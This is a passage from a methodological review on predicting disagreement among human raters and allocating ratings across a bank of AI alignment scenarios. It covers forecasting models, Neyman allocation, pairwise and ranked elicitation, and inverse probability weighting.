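A non-exhaustive search for later work found no study that uses stability or contrast to decide which new scenarios people should rate, but some studies use related ideas. *PolicyPad* (2025) lets experts in mental health and law extend scenarios together and use them to probe a model's behaviour. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), language models generated scenarios in which two values conflict, and other models judged them. The researchers discarded scenarios where the conflict was weak or the wording favoured one side.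 This is an easy way to produce scenarios that look divisive, but a model's judgement that two positions conflict doesn't show that people will disagree about the scenario.

Other researchers choose questions by expected information gain, which is how much an answer should reduce uncertainty about something else. *VISTA* (2026) applies this to individual users, picking each survey question for what it should reveal about the person's other answers and stopping early once it has enough information. *Whom to Query for What* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the problem of rating a scenario bank because it chooses both the questions and the people to ask. In each round, a language model estimates which question would best help predict the group's answers to a separate set of questions. The system sorts the group's members into clusters of similar people and asks one person from each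 cluster. A second model then fills in everyone else's answers from their demographic details and the responses so far.

Ding and colleagues tested the method on three existing opinion datasets. On one of them, it improved predictions of the population's answers by more than 12% in relative terms when it could question only a tenth of the respondents in each round. Their criterion can favor different questions than stability does. A question that splits a group in half has low stability, but it is worth asking under their method only if people's answers help predict their other opinions.

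## Studies that predict disagreement before anyone rates

Before anyone has rated a scenario, a developer can forecast disagreement only from its text. Researchers have mostly tested this on offensive posts, because several large datasets of them include every rater's score. The few tests on chatbot replies have been less successful.

### Two ways to forecast variance

Both methods learn from texts that people have already rated. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A small neural network then learns to predict something about the ratings from the embeddings.

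In direct prediction, the developer calculates the variance of each text's ratings and trains the network to predict that variance with the smallest average squared error. The developer can then rank unrated texts by their predicted variance.

In distribution prediction, the network estimates what share of raters will choose each point on the scale. Suppose it predicts that 40% will give a text a 1, 10% a 2, 10% a 4 and 40% a 5. The mean is 3, and the variance is 0.4 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. The predicted shares also suggest that raters will form two camps, and the developer can calculate the opposition index from them.

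Training this network requires a measure of how wrong a predicted distribution is. A common one, Kullback–Leibler divergence, treats the points on the scale as unrelated categories. Earth Mover's Distance measures how much of the predicted distribution would have to move, and how far, to match the real one. If every rater gives a 1, the distance is 1 for a prediction that they will all give a 2 and 4 for a prediction that they will all give a 5.

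Distribution prediction can make the network's uncertainty look like disagreement among raters. Suppose the network can't distinguish harmless slang, which everyone would give a 1, from a slur, which everyone would give a 5. If a post is equally likely to contain either, the forecast that minimizes expected Kullback–Leibler divergence is half 1s and half 5s. That forecast implies strong disagreement, although raters would agree in either case. Direct prediction would correctly give a variance near 0, because raters agreed on every similar text in the training data.

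### How accurate the forecasts are

Zhang and Çöltekin compared both methods in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*. They trained their networks on half of the texts in each of three datasets, tested them on a quarter, and repeated this with five random splits. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and observed variance.

| Dataset | Scale | Texts | Raters per text | Direct prediction | Distribution prediction with Earth Mover's Distance |
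|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3 points | 35,800 | about 4 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Hate speech | 3 points | 5,990 | about 11 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Toxicity | 5 points | 106,000 | about 5 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The two methods did about equally well. Across all six versions that Zhang and Çöltekin trained, the correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.45 for offensive language and hate speech, and were about 0.3 for toxicity.

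Correlations of this size would help a developer moderately. Suppose the forecasts and the observed variances have a joint normal distribution. With a rank correlation of 0.4, the tenth of texts with the highest forecasts would include a little over a quarter of the tenth on which raters disagreed most. With a correlation of 0.3, it would include about 22%, and a random tenth would include 10%. A developer who relied on the forecasts would therefore find two to three times as many of the most divisive texts as with random sampling, but would still miss about three quarters of them.

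The true accuracy is probably somewhat higher, because a variance calculated from four or five raters is noisy. If half of the differences in observed variance came from chance in who rated each text, a correlation of 0.39 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.55 with the variance in a very large panel. The hate speech dataset had the most raters per text and the highest correlations, which fits this explanation, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

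Zhang and Çöltekin also tested whether the networks could predict if raters would disagree at all. They measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are disputed) with recall (the share of disputed texts that the network flags). On the toxicity data, F1 was about 0.92, the same score a rule that flagged every text would get, because raters disagreed at least slightly on around 85% of the texts.

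The forecasts also clustered around the middle of the range. They distinguished agreement from disagreement fairly well, but not moderate from strong disagreement. The problem was worst for texts that split raters into opposing camps. When the observed opposition index was close to 1, the networks typically predicted about 0.4. Zhang and Çöltekin suggest that such texts were too rare for the networks to learn from, that a few careless raters can create a false split, and that some splits depend on raters' ideology or experience, which the text doesn't reveal.

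Some of these low forecasts may be right. Suppose 80% of people find a post inoffensive and 20% find it offensive. The opposition index for the whole population is 0.4, but four randomly chosen raters will split evenly 15% of the time, which gives an observed index of 1. When that happens, a forecast of 0.4 looks too low even though it is correct for the population.

These forecasts don't reliably rank the most divided texts highest, so their underestimates matter to a developer looking for the sharpest conflicts. Sending extra raters only to texts with a predicted index above 0.7 would probably miss nearly all of those conflicts, and choosing the texts with the highest forecasts would mix extreme cases with moderate ones. It would be safer to assign fewer raters to texts where the forecast predicts agreement, and to look for extreme splits with a small first round of ratings on the rest.

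### Arguments and chatbot replies

In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) used arguments about controversial subjects, which are closer to the contents of a scenario bank. Raters had chosen which human values each argument expressed. One argument for a multi-party political system was that it would bring in fresh ideas. One rater linked this to universalism, and another to achievement and personal security.

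The task was to predict, for each argument and each of eight values, whether four raters would all make the same choice. Models trained directly on past disagreements had F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.80. Models that predicted each rater's choice separately and then checked whether the predictions differed scored only 0.25 to 0.36, below the 0.51 from random guessing.

Predicting raters one by one is risky because every mistake can look like a disagreement. If a model predicts each of four raters correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, about a third of the arguments that all four rate the same will appear disputed. The same problem affects a developer who simulates individual raters and measures how much the simulations differ.

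The size of the gap is less certain. Homayounirad and colleagues paraphrased examples to balance the data for direct prediction, but couldn't do the same for the method that predicts each rater separately. Random guessing had a precision of 0.53, which implies that about half of the cases were disputed, but the models that predicted raters separately had a precision of only 0.31 to 0.40. A method with any skill should beat random guessing on the same cases, so the methods may not have been compared on the same cases.

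In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues attempted similar forecasts for chatbot replies using reward models, which score replies so that developers can train chatbots to produce better ones. A standard reward model gives each reply a single number, but they trained versions that predict either a mean and a variance or the share of raters who will give each score from 1 to 5.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how well these models could recognise pairs of replies on which raters strongly disagreed. They measured the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen divided pair above a randomly chosen pair on which raters agreed, so guessing gives 0.5. The new models reached between 0.58 and 0.65. Standard reward models reached between 0.40 and 0.49 when a small difference between the two replies' scores was used to predict disagreement. A developer therefore can't assume that people will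 disagree about two replies just because a standard reward model scores them almost equally. The new models were built on the small Llama 3 8B, and a larger or newer model might do better.

### Asking a language model for a forecast

A developer with no past ratings can ask a language model to predict how people will rate. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this on hate speech, emotions in online posts and the helpfulness of chatbot replies. They gave the models the raters' instructions, then either asked what proportion of people would, for example, call a post hateful, or asked ten times for the most likely answer and counted the results.

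In 95% of comparisons, asking a model for a proportion predicted the real variance better than asking it repeatedly for the most likely answer. If 60% of people would call a post hateful, a model asked for the most likely answer could correctly say "hateful" all ten times, so its answers would have no variance even though people disagree.

Ni and colleagues also compared conventional models with reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers. On the most divided items, the reasoning models came closer to the real split in only 18% of comparisons. Asking conventional models to think step by step usually helped. They point out that the reasoning models' training rewards a single correct answer, while many of these tasks have several reasonable ones. The reasoning models they tested were from the DeepSeek-R1 series, so newer ones may behave differently. Such percentages also show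 only which method was closer more often, and the closer forecasts could still be poor.

Another approach predicts disagreement from a model's uncertainty about its own answer. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compared human agreement with how strongly a model's probabilities favoured one label. In the BABE dataset, raters agreed more on texts where the models Luna and Sonnet 5 were more certain. The relationship was weaker and less regular for Qwen3-32B, and it varied between datasets.

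A developer can also reword the instructions and see whether the model's answers change. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), most models' answers varied more on texts where human coders had disagreed. Mistral's varied less on those texts, so a developer who relied on it would have sent extra raters to the wrong texts. It would be sensible to first check any model against a small sample of human ratings.

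### Predicting which groups will disagree

A developer may also want to know whether ratings will differ between demographic groups. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried to predict this in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) by giving language models each rater's demographic details. The models estimated how people in general would judge a text, and then whether someone with the rater's profile would find it more or less offensive. The study used three datasets, which averaged 81, 33 and 9 ratings per text.

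Demographic details barely helped the models predict one person's judgement. Without further training, the models' accuracy, averaged over offensive and inoffensive judgements, was 0.587 without the details and at most 0.589 with them. The details improved predictions of average judgements more clearly, raising the rank correlation with the real averages from 0.27 to 0.30 within demographic groups and from 0.43 to 0.54 across all raters. Wang and colleagues explain that personal differences hide the small effects of demographics in individual judgements, but largely cancel out when many people's judgements are averaged.

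Those personal differences were large. No single demographic characteristic explained more than 6.2% of the variation among people rating the same text. Agreement rates between raters from the same group and raters from different groups differed by at most 3.1 percentage points. In these datasets, a developer who looked only for gaps between groups would miss most of the disagreement.

Demographics may matter more when a text is about a particular group. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) used a post's text, the rater's racial group and the group the post targeted to predict whether the rater would call the post toxic. When human annotators had identified the target, the model had an average F1 score of 0.65. A model that added the rater's group to the text as extra words scored 0.55, and one that used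 only the target scored 0.49.

The score fell to 0.59 when the model had to work out the target itself, as it would with new scenarios. Gupta and colleagues also calculated these scores only for raters judging posts about their own group. The results suggest that the relationship between rater and target is useful information, but they don't show how accurately the model predicts differences between groups.

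### Disagreement that isn't about values

Even an accurate forecast may mostly find disagreements that aren't about values. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues traced over 75% of the disagreements they studied to factors such as complexity, verbosity and underspecified prompts. For example, one user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a type of database software. One reply described the server, and the other started acting like one. People who share the same values can disagree about which reply is better because they understand the request differently.

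*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested six features of texts as predictors of disagreement among human coders, and only length had a statistically significant effect. Longer texts take more work to read and contain more details that people can weigh differently. A model trained on such data could partly learn to detect long texts.

Disagreement between language models has a similar limitation. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) compared three models' labels with experts' labels for 825 utterances. The more the models disagreed, the less often their majority vote matched the experts. Model disagreement is therefore a good way to find difficult cases, but an expert may be able to settle them without any conflict of values. The researchers also asked models to imitate individual experts, using the experts' writing and dissertations, but the resulting labels varied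 little.

Looking for replies likely to receive extreme scores may be a better way to find moral disputes about what a chatbot should be willing to do than looking for any kind of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues used one of their reward models to rank prompts from WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests, by how likely their replies were to receive both 1s and 5s. Among the 50 highest-ranked prompts, 21 had some replies that complied with the request and others that refused. Such cases made up only about 5% of the disagreements in their earlier samples. The evidence is only suggestive, because the two sets of prompts came from different sources and Zhang and colleagues classified the 50 themselves instead of asking raters whether they disagreed.

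### Separating ambiguity from conflicting values

People may also give different ratings because they lack information. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) distinguish this ambiguity from disagreement between people who are each sure of their answer. They ask every rater for a range of acceptable scores instead of a single score. They measure ambiguity as the average width of the ranges, and they treat disagreement as high when the ranges overlap less than randomly placed ranges of the same width would.

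Suppose two raters use a scale from 0 to 1, and both accept anything from 0.2 to 0.8. Ambiguity is 0.6. Their ranges overlap completely, compared with an expected overlap of 60%, so disagreement is −0.4. If one rater instead accepts 0.1 to 0.3 and the other accepts 0.7 to 0.9, ambiguity falls to 0.2 and disagreement rises to 0.2. If the first two raters had each given a single score, they might have chosen 0.3 and 0.7, and a developer would have mistaken their uncertainty for disagreement.

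Chen and Zhang tested one remedy for ambiguity and another for disagreement. Raters judged the similarity of 50 pairs of words and the toxicity of 50 Wikipedia comments. Adding context, such as sentences showing how the words were used, reduced ambiguity by 21% for the most ambiguous tenth of the word pairs and 26% for the most ambiguous tenth of the comments. For disagreement, raters discussed a case and wrote a guideline for future raters. The guidelines reduced disagreement by 22% for the most disputed tenth of the word pairs and 11% for the most disputed tenth of the comments.

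Each tenth contained only five items, and because these had the highest scores in the first round, some of the improvement was probably due to chance. Adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2% for the word pairs and 3.5% for the comments. Context can make people more certain of their answers without making them agree more.

A developer studying values could use the same measurements for a different purpose. If the ranges were wide, the developer would have reason to clarify the prompt before paying for more ratings. Narrow ranges that lie far apart would be a reason to recruit more raters, but not to give them a guideline that settles the dispute the developer wants to record.

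This method needs a first round of human ratings, and a language model's uncertainty isn't a good substitute. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), people and models answered questions about court opinions and dissents, and could respond that the answer was unknown or hard to say. The models were less certain on questions where people agreed less. But for most models, the most common mismatch with a person's answer was that the model chose "hard to say" and the person took a side. A model can therefore seem unsure about a question on which people have definite and opposing views.

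Ranges don't show why people disagree either. Two people who firmly disagree about long replies can give the same ranges as two people who firmly disagree about abortion. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs to know the raters' reasons. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, group ratings by the values behind them, either by clustering the raters' written reasons or by matching each rating to a standard list of values. They suggest that this could help identify disagreements caused by conflicting values.

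Written reasons are normally available only after someone has rated a scenario, although Parappan and Henao also allow a language model to infer them. A developer could ask raters in a small pilot to explain each score in a sentence, then train a model to recognise scenarios where people appeal to different values. The pilot would need to cover many kinds of scenario, because a model trained on disputes about religion might not recognise one about medical advice.

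## Sampling theory: what unequal effort can save

A developer who can predict which scenarios people will disagree about still has to decide how many extra ratings to give them. Survey statisticians answered a version of this question in the 1930s, for estimating an average. Their formula often assigns only moderately more ratings to divisive scenarios, and a developer who favours them much more heavily can end up with a worse estimate than uniform sampling would give.

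### The optimal split

The developer starts by sorting the bank into strata, for example scenarios with high and low predicted disagreement, and draws scenarios at random within each. To keep things simple, assume that a new person rates each chosen scenario once. To estimate the group average, the developer multiplies each stratum's mean rating by its share of the bank and adds up the results. If a stratum makes up a share w of the bank and its n ratings have a standard deviation of S, the variance of the estimate is

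sum of w²S²/n over the strata.

One more rating in a stratum that already has n lowers this by w²S²/(n(n + 1)). As *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains, a developer can find the best split by always giving the next rating to the stratum where it lowers the variance most. This keeps wS/n about equal across the strata, which leads to

n = total ratings × wS / (sum of wS over the strata).

The number of ratings each stratum receives is therefore proportional to its size times its standard deviation. Neyman presented this solution, now known as Neyman allocation, in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). *Sample survey theory and methods*, a history published by Statistics Canada, credits the same work with laying the foundations of probability sampling.

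The formula assumes that a rating costs the same in every stratum, as *Optimum Allocation for Adaptive Multi-Wave Sampling in R* (2021) notes. When costs differ, the standard correction is to divide each stratum's wS by the square root of its cost per rating. Disputed scenarios could well cost more to rate, because they tend to be longer.

The standard deviation in the formula reflects differences between scenarios as well as disagreement about each one. If everyone gives the refusal a 5 on half of a stratum's scenarios and a 1 on the other half, the standard deviation is 2 even though nobody disagrees about any scenario. A developer who used predicted disagreement in place of the standard deviation would send that stratum no ratings.

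### Splitting 200 ratings

In an example bank, people largely agree on 80% of the scenarios, where ratings have a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. On the other 20%, the mean is 2.8 and the standard deviation is 1.5. The best split of 200 ratings is proportional to each group's share of the bank times its standard deviation, which is 0.4 for the agreed scenarios and 0.3 for the disputed ones. The agreed scenarios therefore get about 114 ratings and the disputed ones about 86, which makes a disputed scenario three times as likely to be selected as an agreed one.

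| Agreed and disputed ratings | Variance of the group average | Standard error | Uniform ratings needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to chance (uniform sampling) | 0.0048 | 0.069 | 200 |
| 160 and 40 (proportional to size) | 0.00325 | 0.057 | 296 |
| 114 and 86 (Neyman allocation) | 0.00245 | 0.049 | 393 |
| 20 and 180 | 0.0085 | 0.092 | 113 |

About two thirds of the improvement from 0.0048 to 0.00245 comes from dividing the bank into strata, and the rest comes from oversampling the disputed scenarios. Under uniform sampling, the number of ratings from each stratum varies by chance, and drawing a few too many disputed scenarios lowers the average. Fixing the split at 160 to 40 removes this source of error and doesn't require estimating the standard deviations.

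*Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) restates the textbook theorems behind these two gains. Dividing the bank into strata and allocating ratings in proportion to their size lowers the variance by the size-weighted variance of the strata's means, divided by the number of ratings. Switching to the optimal allocation lowers it further by the size-weighted variance of their standard deviations, divided by the same number. If both strata had a mean of 3.92, dividing the bank would save nothing, but oversampling would still cut the variance by a quarter. If their standard deviations were equal, there would be no reason to oversample.

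All these figures assume that the developer weights each stratum by its share of the bank. Without the weights, oversampling would also bias the average.

### Too much targeting

The split of 20 to 180 measures the disputed scenarios very precisely, so they contribute only 0.0005 to the variance. The agreed scenarios contribute the other 0.008. Their ratings vary little, but they make up four fifths of the bank, so 20 ratings are too few.

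A developer has some room for error before this happens. An even split of 100 to 100 gives 0.0025, almost as good as the best possible. Targeting does worse than a proportional split once more than about 138 ratings go to disputed scenarios, and worse than uniform sampling beyond about 162.

Prediction errors can lead a developer to exceed these limits. If they estimated that the disputed scenarios had 36 times the standard deviation of the others, when the true ratio is 3, the formula would assign 20 ratings to the agreed scenarios and 180 to the disputed ones. Hardly anyone would guess 36, but a small pilot can produce an even more extreme ratio. If 71% of ratings in the agreed stratum are 4s, five pilot ratings will all be 4s nearly one time in five. The estimated standard deviation is then 0, and the formula assigns all 200 ratings to the disputed scenarios.

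Sorting scenarios into the wrong stratum raises the variance even when the split of ratings looks moderate. Suppose a forecast labels 20% of the bank as disputed, but only half of those scenarios really are. A forecast with a rank correlation of 0.55 would do roughly this well if forecasts and true disagreement were jointly normal, and 0.55 was the optimistic estimate for offensive posts. The disputed scenarios that the forecast misses fall into the larger stratum and raise its standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.85. With 114 ratings in the larger stratum and 86 in the smaller, the variance is 0.0048, which is no improvement on uniform sampling. With 20 in the larger and 180 in the smaller, it is 0.023, almost five times as high as under uniform sampling.

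*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that proportional allocation minimises a worst-case error bound that holds whatever the spread within each stratum. This is a reason to fall back on it when the standard deviations are unknown. Neyman allocation can do better when the spreads differ a lot, but the developer has to estimate them first.

A compromise works well in this example. With a split halfway between the two, at 137 and 63, the variance is 0.0026 if the forecast is right. If only half of the scenarios labelled as disputed really are, the variance is 0.0044, which is about the lowest any split could reach with that forecast. The developer can then collect ratings in several waves and update the standard deviations after each one.

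### More scenarios or more raters

So far each scenario has had one rating. Using the same number of ratings on fewer scenarios, with several raters each, increases the variance of a group average, which the earlier formula gives as B/N + W/(N × K). Suppose the between-scenario variance (B) is 0.5, the within-scenario variance (W) is 1 and there are 600 ratings. Rating 600 scenarios once each gives a variance of 0.0025, while rating 120 scenarios five times each gives 0.0058. With five raters per scenario, a developer would need 1,400 ratings to match the variance from 600 single ratings.

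The advantage of breadth shrinks if new scenarios are expensive. When adding a scenario costs C times as much as one rating, the best number of raters per scenario is √(C × W/B). If experts write the replies and each scenario costs as much as eight ratings, the best number is four. When language models write the replies, as they did for Chen and colleagues, a new scenario costs very little. Breadth is also limited in a small bank, because a developer who has already rated every scenario can only add raters.

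The calculation also assumes that each of the 600 ratings comes from a different person. Suppose 0.2 of the within-scenario variance comes from some raters being harsher than others, and 40 people rate 15 scenarios each. Differences in harshness then average out over 40 people instead of 600, and the variance rises from 0.0025 to about 0.0072. In that case, recruiting more people would help much more than adding scenarios.

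Simulations by Pandita and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. They used safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, all judged by the same 123 people. When the same simulated panel rated every conversation, they needed 5,000 ratings, from 40 people, to tell a better model from a worse one by accuracy. Their paper *Forest vs Tree* treated the ratings of different conversations as unconnected, and there 1,000 ratings were enough, with one per conversation. The two simulations differ in other ways too, but with a fixed panel, one rating per conversation would leave the whole comparison to one person's judgement.

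Measuring disagreement itself requires repeated ratings. *More Labels or Cases?* (Gruber, Hechinger and colleagues, 2024) studied a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. The study varied the number of examples and the number of labels per example, then tried to estimate the boundaries between the underlying classes. This worked reasonably well with a few examples and many labels for each, but failed with many examples and few labels for each. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues) similarly found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison of two models more reproducible on a fixed budget.

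Such results can be misleading for a scenario bank. On social media comments rated for toxicity, Pandita and colleagues needed 2,500 ratings, one per comment, to detect the worse model by accuracy. When they compared whole distributions of answers, they needed only 1,000 ratings, but these covered only about eight comments, with 120 ratings each. Eight comments can be enough in a simulation where the worse model has added noise on every comment, but eight scenarios couldn't represent a group's views on a varied bank. Pandita and colleagues haven't checked their recommendations on newly collected ratings because that was beyond their lab's budget.

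Other studies favour rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rankings were consistently more stable when each document had one rating than when half as many documents had two. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that, in three collections of emotion labels, the second extra label on an item improved predictions only about a third to two fifths as much as the first. In its budget simulation, spreading labels across items did better than concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 settings, and significantly so in 14. The paper warns that this isn't a universal rule.

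These findings are compatible because a developer can learn about disagreement in a whole stratum without learning much about any one scenario. If scores were normally distributed with equal variance in every scenario, rating 300 scenarios twice each would estimate the average within-scenario variance with a standard error of about 8%, but the variance of a single scenario with a standard error of about 140%. Two raters per scenario are therefore enough to find out which kinds of scenario divide people, but describing a particular dispute takes many more.

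### Comparing replies instead of scoring them

The form of the question also limits what a developer can learn. Many preference datasets contain only votes between two replies, which are easy to give. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) proves that such votes can hide the structure of a disagreement, no matter how many people vote.

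Their example has three options, a, b and c. In the first population, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the second, half rank them a, b, c and half rank them c, b, a, like the two camps in scenario C. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations. But if people choose their favourite of all three, option a gets a third of the votes in the first population and half in the second.

Ouaguenouni and colleagues classify measures of disagreement by the largest set of options that people must choose from. Pairs are enough for the agreement index, which averages how one-sided the pairwise votes are. Rank variance, which measures how much an option's position differs between people, requires sets of three. Let p(ab) be the share who prefer a to b, p(ac) the share who prefer a to c, and p(abc) the share who put a first among the three. The rank variance of a is then

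p(ab)(1 − p(ab)) + p(ac)(1 − p(ac)) + 2 × (p(abc) − p(ab)p(ac)).

This gives 0.67 for the mixed population and 1 for the divided one.

Sets of three are also enough for divisiveness. To calculate it for option a, a developer splits people into those who prefer a to another option b and those who prefer b to a, and finds the gap between a's average rank in the two camps. The developer repeats this for every other option and averages the gaps. Divisiveness can stay the same when the camps change size. If half the people rank one of 15 options first and half rank it last, its rank variance is 49 and its divisiveness is 14. If only 5% rank it first and everyone else ranks it last, rank variance falls to 9.31 but divisiveness stays at 14. Divisiveness is therefore better for finding a small minority with opposite views, and rank variance is better for finding an even split.

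Even sets of three replies can't always distinguish a population with one main cluster of opinion from one with two, and sets of four or five may be needed. Pairs are enough in some other cases, such as when the replies run in a known order from cautious to compliant and each person likes replies less the further they are from their favourite. Then 50–50 splits on every pair among three replies could come only from two opposing camps.

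The number of people required depends on how much each person does. Ouaguenouni and colleagues use the term "chain" for a task in which a person compares two options, then compares the winner with a third. In a ranking, a person puts a whole set in order. For a scenario with five replies, a developer might want the first-choice shares in every set of three to be accurate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence overall. There are ten such sets, and each needs about 1,418 answers under the paper's proof. Chains would take about 14,180 people making two comparisons each. If everyone ranked all five replies, each person would cover all ten sets, so about 1,418 people would be enough, making about seven comparisons each. These figures follow the derivation in the paper's appendix, because the formula for rankings in the main text doesn't match it.

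The guarantee is deliberately cautious, but the numbers of raters are still far above the two per group in the SPICA bank. A developer could afford this precision for only a few important scenarios. SPICA's format does collect ratings efficiently, because someone who scores all five replies also ranks them, apart from ties, and so gives information on every set of three.

Developers can't safely use logic to fill in the comparisons missing from a chain. If someone prefers a to b and b to c, it follows that they prefer a to c, but chains allow such inferences more often for some people than for others. In one example from Ouaguenouni and colleagues, half the population prefers c to a, but combining direct and inferred answers gives an estimate of only 25%.

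Their proofs also assume that people answer truthfully and without error, but up to 26.7% of Mitic and colleagues' participants changed their answer to the same question. Long rankings can also distort the sample. In analysing a survey on the 2017 French presidential election, Ouaguenouni and colleagues kept only the respondents who had ranked all 22 candidates. Marine Le Pen did worse in these rankings than her first-round vote share of about 21% would suggest, probably because her supporters were less likely to complete the list. Ranking five replies is much easier, but a developer should still check who drops out.

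## Sampling theory: how a targeted sample distorts group averages

The shortage of Le Pen's supporters that distorted the French rankings was accidental. When a developer deliberately oversamples disputed scenarios, the resulting error is easier to predict and, with good records, to correct.

### How far the averages move

The true group average in the example bank is 0.8 × 4.2 + 0.2 × 2.8 = 3.92. Neyman allocation gave 114 ratings to the agreed scenarios and 86, or 43%, to the disputed ones, so the plain average of the ratings is

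(114 × 4.2 + 86 × 2.8) / 200 = 3.60.

The error is the extra share of disputed scenarios times the difference between the two means, or 0.23 × (2.8 − 4.2) = −0.32. Collecting 2,000 ratings in the same proportions would give 3.60 again, but the smaller standard error would make the wrong figure look more certain.

Oversampling disputed scenarios distorts a group's average rating only if their mean differs from that of the other scenarios. Strong disagreement limits what the mean can be. When half of a group gives a reply a 1 and half gives it a 5, the mean is 3, whereas a group that agrees can have a mean anywhere on the scale. Oversampling disputes therefore tends to pull averages towards the middle. This usually makes a group that likes most replies look less favourable than it is, and a group that dislikes most replies look more favourable.

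Targeted sampling can distort comparisons between groups by a larger factor. Suppose two groups give identical ratings on the agreed scenarios, and one group's ratings are 1.5 points higher on all the disputed ones. The true gap between their averages is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 points. In the targeted sample it is 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.645, more than twice as large. With the more extreme split of 20 and 180 ratings, it would be 1.35. The sample still gives the correct 1.5-point gap on disputed scenarios, but it overstates how often the groups differ by that much.

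### Weighting each rating by its chance of selection

Suppose the bank contains 1,000 scenarios, of which 800 are agreed and 200 are disputed. An agreed scenario has an inclusion probability of 114/800, or 14.25%, and a disputed one has 86/200, or 43%. Each agreed scenario in the sample therefore represents about 7.02 scenarios in the bank, and each disputed one represents about 2.33. Counting every rating that many times gives

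(114 × 4.2 × 800/114 + 86 × 2.8 × 200/86) / 1,000 = 3.92.

The same weights bring the gap between the two groups back to 0.3. This is inverse probability weighting, and the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson published the general version in 1952. It doesn't require strata. Let r be the rating that a scenario would get, π its inclusion probability and N the number of scenarios in the bank. The estimate is

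(1/N) × sum of r/π over the selected scenarios.

A scenario adds r/π to the sum with probability π and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds π × r/π = r. Summing these expected contributions over the whole bank and dividing by N gives the group average. Poor forecasts of disagreement make the estimate noisier, but they don't bias it.

A developer who keeps the whole bank and varies the number of raters can use a simpler correction, which is to average the ratings within each scenario and then average across scenarios. With two raters on each agreed scenario and ten on each disputed one, this gives 3.92, whereas the plain average of all the ratings is 3.42. If some people are also more likely than others to receive a given scenario, the correction should use the probability of each scenario-rater pair, which is the scenario's inclusion probability times the chance that the person receives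 it once it is included.

Many systems choose scenarios one at a time and update their forecasts after each rating. The probabilities then keep changing, and no scenario can come up twice. Farquhar and colleagues show that simply dividing by the probability of each draw no longer gives the right answer, and they derive a weight that does. If draw number m out of M picks a scenario that had probability q, its weight is

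1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

Under uniform sampling, every draw gets a weight of 1. On the first of 200 draws from a bank of 1,000 scenarios, a scenario twice as likely to be drawn as under uniform sampling gets a weight of 0.60, and one half as likely gets 1.80. The weights become more even as the sample covers more of the bank.

### What the weights require

The developer has to record each scenario's inclusion probability when drawing the sample, because it may be impossible to reconstruct later. If a researcher handpicks interesting scenarios from a bank, they have no known inclusion probabilities.

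*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website that keeps such records. Visitors type a question, compare replies from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The sampling rule favours pairs of models for which one more vote would narrow the confidence interval most. If the votes on two pairs are equally variable, a pair with 100 votes is about 31 times as likely to be sampled next as a pair with 1,000. Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's contribution by the probability of sampling its pair, so the ranking is an estimate of what uniform sampling of pairs would show. These weights correct only for the choice of models. Visitors choose the questions, and no weight can make those questions typical of another population.

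Weighting requires every scenario to have a nonzero inclusion probability, which rules out always taking the top of a ranking. Suppose a developer with perfect forecasts rates the 200 scenarios with the highest predicted disagreement. All 200 were certain to be selected, so they get equal weights and their average stays at 2.8. The developer has no ratings for the other 800 scenarios, whose mean could be anything from 1 to 5, so the group average could be anything from 1.36 to 4.56. Farquhar and colleagues calculate that their weighted estimate would omit the contribution of items with no chance of selection. Here the estimate would be 0.56, which is below the scale's minimum of 1.

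They suggest two ways to avoid the problem. A developer can convert the forecasts into probabilities with a softmax function, which makes high-ranked scenarios more likely to be picked without excluding any. Or the developer can pick at random with some small probability and take the top-ranked scenario the rest of the time. But a small probability may not be enough for a good estimate. Picking at random 10% of the time would put only about 18 of the 200 ratings on agreed scenarios, which is close to the split of 20 and 180 that did worse than uniform sampling. Picking at random half the time would put about 85 there.

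The average also needs a defined population of scenarios. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) fixes a pool of unlabelled test inputs before choosing any, and requires the expected estimate to equal the model's average loss over that pool. A developer who adds provocative scenarios or deletes dull ones halfway through a study changes the population the average describes. It would be better to keep late additions in a separate stratum and report them separately.

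### When weights make an estimate noisier

A scenario with an inclusion probability of 1% counts as 100 scenarios if it enters the sample. In a bank of 1,000 scenarios, changing its rating from 1 to 5 raises the estimated group average by 0.4 points. A developer can prevent such a large weight by setting a minimum inclusion probability.

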